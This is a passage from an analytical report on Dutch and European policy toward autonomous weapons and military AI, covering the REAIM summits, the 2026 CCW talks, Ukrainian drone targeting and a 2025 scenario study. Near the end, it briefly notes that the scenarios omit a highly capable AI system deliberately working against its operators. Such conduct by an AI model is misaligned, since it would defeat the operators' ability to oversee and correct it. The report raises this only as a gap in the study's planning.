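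Supporters of a treaty object that the voluntary principles in the 2020 proposal restrain only those already inclined to restraint. A treaty gives governments something to hold each other to, and survives a change of leadership better than a declaration does. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans complained that campaigners and some politicians framed the debate in alarmist terms. Their complaint may be fair about the phrase "killer robots", but it does not answer the objection.

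Sibylle Bauer, director of studies at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned of a different problem in *New technologies and armament* (Bauer, 2020), the "illusion of human control". A person may formally make the decision but have too much information and too little time to consider it properly. Bauer was concerned especially with hypersonic missiles and nuclear escalation, but the point applies to any fast weapon. This is a problem for the 2020 grid, because a system can be only moderately automated, with a human approving each step, and still leave that human no real choice.

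Bauer shared much of the Clingendael outlook, including an interest in confidence-building, codes of conduct and talking to companies, and she was not calling for a ban. She differed in suggesting that states organise arms control around a purpose, such as protecting civilians or preserving human control, instead of a type of weapon. One model was the "catch-all" clause in export law, which lets a government stop the export of an unlisted product if it knows or suspects that the buyer will put the product to an undesirable use. States might agree on similar controls for weapons beyond any human control. They would not need a complete list of technologies, but they would still have to agree on which uses are undesirable. EU members had failed to do so when they discussed a catch-all clause for human rights abuses.

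### The 2021 advice and the government's answer

In June 2020 the Dutch government asked its advisers to update their 2015 report. In 2021 the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee CAVV urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they defined as weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. They argued that existing law already rules these out, since such weapons cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, and that a new protocol to the CCW should make this explicit. They called weapons with some human control "semi-autonomous", wanted more specific rules for them, and advised the Netherlands to invest in them. They still rejected a moratorium.

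The advisers were as pessimistic about great-power relations as Klijn and Okano-Heijmans had been, but they drew a different conclusion. They thought a binding protocol was worth pursuing even though consensus had become less likely. They also recommended codes of conduct and regular consultations between government, companies, civil society and researchers, as softer measures that could accompany a protocol.

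The recommendation on consultations resembles the idea of a trusted community in Clingendael's *Managing RAS*, but there is no evidence that it came from that paper. The advice's 139 endnotes cite an HCSS paper on governing autonomous weapons and a 2018 Clingendael article on AI, but not *Managing RAS*. The Advisory Council on International Affairs consulted experts from HCSS and SIPRI's German counterpart, and Kayser of PAX, but lists nobody from Clingendael among those it consulted. Bibi van Ginkel, who had been at Clingendael in 2015, was again on the committee. By 2021 many people thought that governments should talk to technology companies, so the council could have made the recommendation without drawing on the paper.

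Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence, accepted the recommendation of a ban in full. They acknowledged that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted only to clarify existing law. However, they attached conditions, warning that a broad definition might outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, that a narrow one might have no practical effect, and that the ban would work only if every state developing such weapons joined. They declined to adopt a definition of meaningful human control because the control needed against a missile at sea differs from the control needed in a crowded city.

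This moved Dutch policy towards hard law rather than the approach the 2020 paper had favoured. The change was limited, because the government had already ruled out such weapons for its own forces in 2016. Hoekstra and Ollongren also announced an international conference on military AI. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans had suggested that the Netherlands organise conferences on autonomous weapons with companies and other countries, but the ministers did not mention their paper.

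### The REAIM summits

The conference became the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea led the initiative, and summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a legally non-binding document, so the series is a fair test of whether states will accept principles more readily than binding rules.

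More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. More than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, 85 states attended, but by late February only 40 had endorsed the document, not including the United States or China.

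The decline fits the weaknesses that Klijn and Okano-Heijmans had listed. The American government changed between the second and third summits, and nothing obliged the new one to continue. RSIS also attributed the loss of momentum to the summit's delay and to worsening relations between Washington and both China and Europe. The two sponsoring countries did take some of the work to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

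An expert commission set up alongside the summits had recommended a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. Both resemble the trusted community but are more open. The A Coruña document included neither, which RSIS attributed to the cost of maintaining new bodies. The omission suggests that states which readily sign principles are slower to pay for the regular, long-term contact on which the 2020 proposal depends. It doesn't show that trusted communities are unworkable, because a small Dutch forum would be cheaper.

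### The CCW talks of 2026

In September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts completed a report containing a "set of elements" for governing autonomous weapons. *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, an HCSS analysis (Willemsen, 2026), found that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that build these weapons. The analysis recommends stronger technical standards, renewed legal review whenever someone modifies a system, and organised advice from industry and independent experts. Klijn and Okano-Heijmans had complained about the marginal role of companies six years earlier. Their criticism still applies, but nobody has yet shown that their remedy works.

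The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

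Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, and openly wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and states were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

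States now have until 2028 to do so, with no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Russia or the United States can still block any outcome of the talks.

Klijn and Okano-Heijmans were therefore right that a binding agreement including the great powers was a distant prospect, but less right that softer instruments are easier to agree on. In the same year, 98 states supported a binding instrument and 40 endorsed the voluntary REAIM document. These numbers are not strictly comparable, since calling for a treaty is easier than ratifying one, and REAIM covers all military uses of AI. Still, in 2026 support was lacking among the most powerful states, for both voluntary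 principles and binding rules.

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but would not bind either country. In 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren thought it "highly doubtful" that an agreement without the major military powers could be effective, and preferred to stay with the CCW. If the treaty's supporters leave, the Dutch government will have to decide whether it still holds that view.

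## AI in European rearmament and Dutch national security, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 European governments were rearming quickly. Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine was in its fourth year, and President Trump's return had made American protection less certain. Clingendael's researchers wrote mostly about how Europe could get military AI in time and what would happen if other countries controlled it. They wrote much less about limits on its use.

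### Stijnman's alert on ReArm Europe

Erik Stijnman is an active-duty lieutenant colonel on secondment from the Dutch army to Clingendael's Security Unit. In *ReArm Europe*, Stijnman (2025) argued that the EU's rearmament plan lacked a workable short-term strategy for military AI. The paper is an "alert", a short commentary for policymakers and military experts.

Stijnman's argument starts from a warning by Rear Admiral Reesink, the director of the Dutch military intelligence service MIVD. In December 2024 Reesink said that Russia, despite its losses in Ukraine, was building up its stocks of weapons and munitions faster than NATO. Moscow could be ready for an armed conflict with NATO before 2030, he said, which was one of the scenarios he took into account. In March 2025 the EU presented ReArm Europe, a plan to let member states spend some €800 billion more on defence, and a white paper on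 being ready by 2030. The white paper calls AI a disruptive innovation but includes it only as part of one of seven critical capabilities. Stijnman suspected that its drafters only partly understood what AI does for an army.

He explained it with the theory of architectural innovation, which the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark set out in 1990. They observed that a product can change a great deal when a company puts its parts together differently, even if the parts themselves hardly change. In one of their examples, a portable fan has much the same motor and blades as a ceiling fan, but a company that is good at making one may be bad at making the other.

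Stijnman applied this to weapons. AI can have what he called a "disruptive effect" by linking air defence, artillery, drones and ammunition supply into one system without changing the individual weapons. He called generative AI, which produces new text, images or plans from patterns in its training data, a "disruptive technology" when it provides services that did not exist before, such as a battle plan continually redrafted as intelligence comes in. In his account, Ukraine concentrates on the first use, while China pursues both. Chinese developers are working on a virtual assistant, based on large language models, that would draft plans for commanders in near real time and help them conduct psychological operations.

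The distinction is less clear than the labels suggest, because Stijnman gives ammunition supply as an example of linking existing systems and the distribution of artillery shells as an example of generative AI. The labels are also easy to confuse. The web page introducing the alert, Clingendael's *ReArm Europe* (2025), recommends AI as a "disruptive technology" for the short term, which is the opposite of what Stijnman wrote.

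Much of the equipment Europe is ordering will arrive after 2030, so Stijnman wanted governments to use AI first to connect the weapons they already have, and to turn to generative AI later. He wanted the European Defence Agency, through which EU members cooperate on military equipment, to help coordinate this, because manufacturers cannot be expected to make their products work together on their own. Ukraine had combined Soviet-era and Western equipment, but only because it was fighting a war for survival.

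Later work by Clingendael and HCSS supports him on delivery times, at least for tanks. *Catching up* (Stoelinga, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany ordered 105 Leopard 2 tanks in 2024 and expects them only by 2030. Norway ordered 54 in 2023 for delivery between 2026 and 2028. Poland went to South Korea instead, and by the end of 2024 had received 84 of the 180 tanks it ordered in 2022.

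Slow tank deliveries are a good reason to improve existing equipment, but not to postpone generative AI until after 2030, because planning software does not depend on tank production. Stijnman may have had other reasons for the delay, such as reliability, but he did not give them.

### How much of the Ukrainian speed-up is due to AI

Stijnman's main evidence is the sensor-to-shooter time, the time between detecting a target and firing at it. He wrote that Ukrainian forces needed 12 to 48 hours for a new target before 2022, and 3 to 15 minutes by 2025. Depending on which times are compared, that is 48 to 960 times faster. Comparing the fastest times with each other gives a factor of 240, and comparing the slowest gives 192.

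Stijnman gave no source for these figures. The starting point also makes comparison difficult, because before 2022 the front in the Donbas hardly moved and ceasefire agreements restricted the use of heavy weapons. Those restrictions, rather than the technology, may have caused some of the delay.

Other things changed along with AI. Ukraine acquired huge numbers of drones, which watch the front continuously and can often attack what they find. It also built DELTA, a cloud-based system in which units share what they see. A soldier who spots a vehicle on a drone's video feed and marks it on a shared map has probably saved most of those hours already, without any AI. Small AI models, which Ukrainian companies train on small datasets for particular equipment, can then help to recognise the vehicle or steer the drone. Stijnman credited the combination of these models and the network, without trying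 to separate their effects. In *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill also look for lessons in the whole system of drone warfare, drawing on interviews with soldiers, officials and civilians.

If most of the improvement comes from drones and the network, Stijnman's case for connecting existing weapons gets stronger, but it becomes mainly a case for shared data standards and communications. Europe could begin with those even if the AI proved disappointing.

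### Speed and human control

The alert does not discuss human control or the law of war, which were central to Clingendael's earlier work on autonomous weapons. This is a serious omission because the paper recommends firing sooner, and three minutes is little time for the conscious, well-informed decision that the 2015 advisory committee required.

Faster targeting can sometimes be safer for civilians, however. In 12 hours, a truck may leave and a street may fill with people, so a commander who sees the target now can judge it better than one who relies on a 12-hour-old report. The danger is that targets arrive faster than people can check them, creating what Bauer called the "illusion of human control". Stijnman's proposal includes no safeguard against this.

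The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 made the issue more urgent. WiredGov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) cites claims that the United States struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than 40 an hour, and warns that armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. Planners can prepare a target list well before a war, so the rate alone does not show how carefully anyone checked each target, but a staff must still be able to account for that many decisions.

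In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Dutch minister Brekelmans (2026) described Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. Ukraine had smuggled 117 drones into Russia and trained them with AI to recognise strategic bombers. By the minister's account, the drones navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck. He said AI could help commanders limit collateral damage, but that governments must be honest about its risks.

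Taken literally, his description fits an autonomous weapon system. The system would do well on the 2015 committee's tests, because a strategic bomber is hard to mistake for anything civilian and is parked on a military airfield.

### Who controls the network

Connecting weapons requires cloud computing, communications and regular software updates, and Europe buys much of this from American companies. That dependence, which Stijnman did not discuss, is the main subject of *Catching up*, written by three current or former Clingendael researchers and two HCSS analysts under the PROGRESS programme.

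Stoelinga and colleagues found that Europe is fairly strong in command software. NATO headquarters widely use SitaWare, a Danish product. But the underlying systems are often American, such as Link 16, which military aircraft use to share information. The British defence ministry's cloud runs on Microsoft Azure, and the German army's depends on Google for key functions. France has tried harder to be independent. It started the ARTEMIS.IA programme so that its armed forces could analyse large amounts of sensor data without Palantir, an American data company, but has not yet fully deployed it.

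Several European governments use Palantir's software in defence and policing, Euronews (2026) reported. The Pentagon has reportedly used it to select targets in Iran. A European army that relies on such a supplier for targeting could lose much of its speed if the supplier or the American government withdrew the service.

Stoelinga and colleagues found no direct evidence of a "kill switch" in the F-35 fighter or other American weapons. They argued that Washington would not need one, since it could withhold software updates, munitions or spare parts. Ukraine has faced somewhat similar restrictions. Elon Musk limited its use of his Starlink satellite network over certain areas, and the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025.

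Complete independence would be very expensive. The report instead recommends that Europe concentrate on the systems that determine whether it can act at all, such as digital infrastructure, command and control, sensors and secure communications, and accept some dependence elsewhere. This is a sensible correction to Stijnman's plan, but it also slows the plan down. Using American cloud services is probably the quickest way to connect European weapons by 2030, but building European ones first is the safest, so governments must give up some speed or some safety.

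Drones present less of a dilemma because Europe can make small ones itself, although Stoelinga and colleagues described that production as fragmented and poorly standardised. They found the largest gaps in bigger drones that fly long distances or at high altitude, for which Europe depends on the United States and Israel.

The Dutch government is drawing on Ukraine's experience with drones. According to Dutch News' *Dutch sign drone deal with Ukraine* (2026), the manufacturer VDL will build attack and surveillance drones with a Ukrainian company at its plant in Born, and defence minister Yesilgöz announced €248 million for producing drones for Ukraine. The Netherlands also plans drone units in all its combat branches. According to UNITED24 Media's *Netherlands Becomes First NATO Member to Deploy Drone Units*, General Onno Eichelsheim, the chief of defence, said this would work only in close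 cooperation with manufacturers, because the technology needs constant updates.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In November 2025 Clingendael published *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of AI and Dutch security written for the AIVD, the general intelligence service, and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. Maaike Okano-Heijmans, who had co-written the 2020 proposal on autonomous weapons, was one of its four authors. The intelligence services already had their own analysis, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, 2024), which compared AI's effect on society to that of electricity. Clingendael's study added a set of possible futures.

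The researchers interviewed experts, reviewed literature and held a workshop in spring 2025 with people from think tanks, the government and the AI sector. They outlined four futures based on whether the Netherlands and the EU would have access to the latest AI and how far AI would spread through daily life, then added the availability of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a further factor. They developed only the three futures that differed most from the present. Each is a short story set around 2029 or 2030, followed by an analysis of its effect on six national security interests, such as territorial security and the international legal order.

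| Scenario | Who has advanced AI | Military threats | Cyber and information threats | Impact on the six interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam | Almost everyone, through open-source models | Autonomous weapons spread to terrorists and criminals; drone swarms can overload air-traffic radar | More people can carry out cyber-attacks; hospitals may install AI tools that spy on them | Medium for five, low for one |
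| A Fragile Power (Im)Balance | The US and China lead, but others can compete | One invention can suddenly make existing weapons obsolete; companies develop weapons with little democratic control | AI agents spread personalised propaganda faster than people can moderate it | High for three, medium for three |
| White Flag Festival | Only the US and China | European forces use second-rate technology and do not control the underlying systems | Foreign suppliers can control infrastructure through updates | High for all six |

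In the first story, a swarm of drones that constantly changes course to avoid jamming hits five container ships in Rotterdam, and the police cannot tell who sent it. In the second, the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap energy weapon against missiles, and China copies it for Russia, making Ukraine's drones and missiles useless. In the third, Trump forces the EU to choose between American and Chinese technology. Russia, which depends on China, fares even worse, because Chinese companies use "security updates" to take control of Russian industry and power grids.

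These are illustrations, and the researchers gave them no probabilities. They described their method as exploring what could happen instead of forecasting what will. That is reasonable when forecasts quickly become outdated, but it gives the AIVD no way to decide which threat to spend the most money on. The researchers also left out the future closest to the present, which makes it hard to see how much worse the other three would be.

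The impact ratings are also questionable. In the Rotterdam scenario, only the international legal order is rated "low", yet the analysis describes states ignoring or disagreeing about the rules on autonomous weapons and cyber operations, and a Netherlands less able to uphold international law.

Gomes and colleagues cited unexplained drone flights at European airports in September 2025 and a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia that August to show that the Rotterdam scenario was "far from science fiction". These incidents show that drones are a threat, but as they describe them, none involved AI, so they are weak evidence for the part of the scenario that depends on open-source models.

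### Advice to The Hague and Brussels

Gomes and colleagues made seven recommendations, two of which directly address physical threats. The first is to license and register high-risk consumer machines, such as advanced drones and humanoid robots, and to make their manufacturers responsible for safety. It would also require geofencing, which uses satellite navigation to keep drones out of forbidden areas. These measures would stop careless users and help police trace owners. They would do less against the attackers in the Rotterdam story, who could build their own drones and run open-source software without the geofence.

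The second is to have independent inspectors audit and certify software updates for any machine that can move by itself, because one malicious update could compromise thousands of machines at once. An audit does not help when a supplier withholds an update, which is what Stoelinga and colleagues feared with the F-35.

Most of the other recommendations concern civilian life. The researchers wanted more teaching of media literacy, rapid warnings about disinformation, human oversight wherever an algorithm's fairness is in doubt, and a right to deal with a person in places such as courts. They wanted the EU to enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, its laws on AI and online platforms, despite calls from companies and some politicians for a pause. To reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, they proposed raising Dutch spending on research and development from 2.23 percent of GDP in 2023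 to at least 3 percent, and using European governments' joint buying power for AI chips and cloud services. They also proposed a minister for digital affairs, under the prime minister, to coordinate these measures.

The Dutch government has since adopted a similar aim in its international AI strategy, which seeks to reduce dependence on non-European suppliers, according to Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie*. This similarity does not show that the Clingendael study influenced the strategy.

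The 2025 study presents uncontrolled military AI as dangerous, and autonomous weapons spread in all three of its scenarios. Yet none of its seven recommendations deals with how armed forces use AI, so an intelligence service would find no advice there on the subject. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover it either, because the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In 2020 Okano-Heijmans had favoured voluntary principles for autonomous weapons. In 2025 she and her colleagues asked for binding rules, which is compatible with her earlier position because these rules were for consumer machines inside the EU, where a legislature can impose them.

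### Leaving out artificial general intelligence

The study excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it loosely defines as AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as humans across most tasks. It describes all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", meaning statistical models trained for a specific domain. That was already a poor description of language models in 2025, since a single model could write software, translate and summarise intelligence reports.

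Forecasts made in 2026 differ on how much the exclusion matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The two forecasts concern different things, and the survey's standard was very demanding.

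A study that looks five years ahead can safely ignore AGI if the survey's dates are right, but if Legg's are right, it has left out something more likely than not. Scenarios are supposed to cover what could happen, which is a reason to include AGI, and one of the study's four futures could have done so. The client's government also takes the possibility seriously. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government named AGI as an example of the breakthrough that the United States and China are spending heavily to reach first.

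The omission matters less because the second and third scenarios already include AI agents that replace many professionals and a world in which two countries own all the best systems. But in all three scenarios, the danger comes from the people, companies or governments that control the AI, or from ordinary mistakes. None includes a highly capable system that deliberately works against its operators, though a security service has reason to plan for that possibility.

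### Other work in 2026

The security and defence pages of Clingendael's annual report for 2025 cover hybrid warfare, the Arctic and a Russian drone incursion into Poland, but do not mention military AI. The institute's researchers on technology and geopolitics have done more. In 2026, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans published a policy brief on European cloud sovereignty and an opinion article arguing that the Netherlands must be at the forefront of AI to stay safe. Their colleagues also commented in the media on Palantir and on possible Dutch participation in an AI combat aircraft project.

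AI was also the theme of the annual PROGRESS day on 26 November 2026. Willemsen (2026), in *AI op het wereldtoneel en verantwoord AI-gebruik centraal tijdens 'Dag van Progress'*, writes that the day covered AI's effect on think tanks and its effect on military capabilities, economic competition and the balance of power, where the ministries want a better grip on the opportunities and risks. The year before, one of four parallel sessions was about working with AI models, and others covered digital sovereignty and the defence industry's separation from the United States, according to HCSS's *Dag van Progress 2025*.

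In 2025 Clingendael's researchers used their own AI model to examine more than 600,000 messages on X for anti-Western narratives, and the institute set up a working group on generative AI. It planned to discuss with its main partners in 2026 the ethics of using AI for research.
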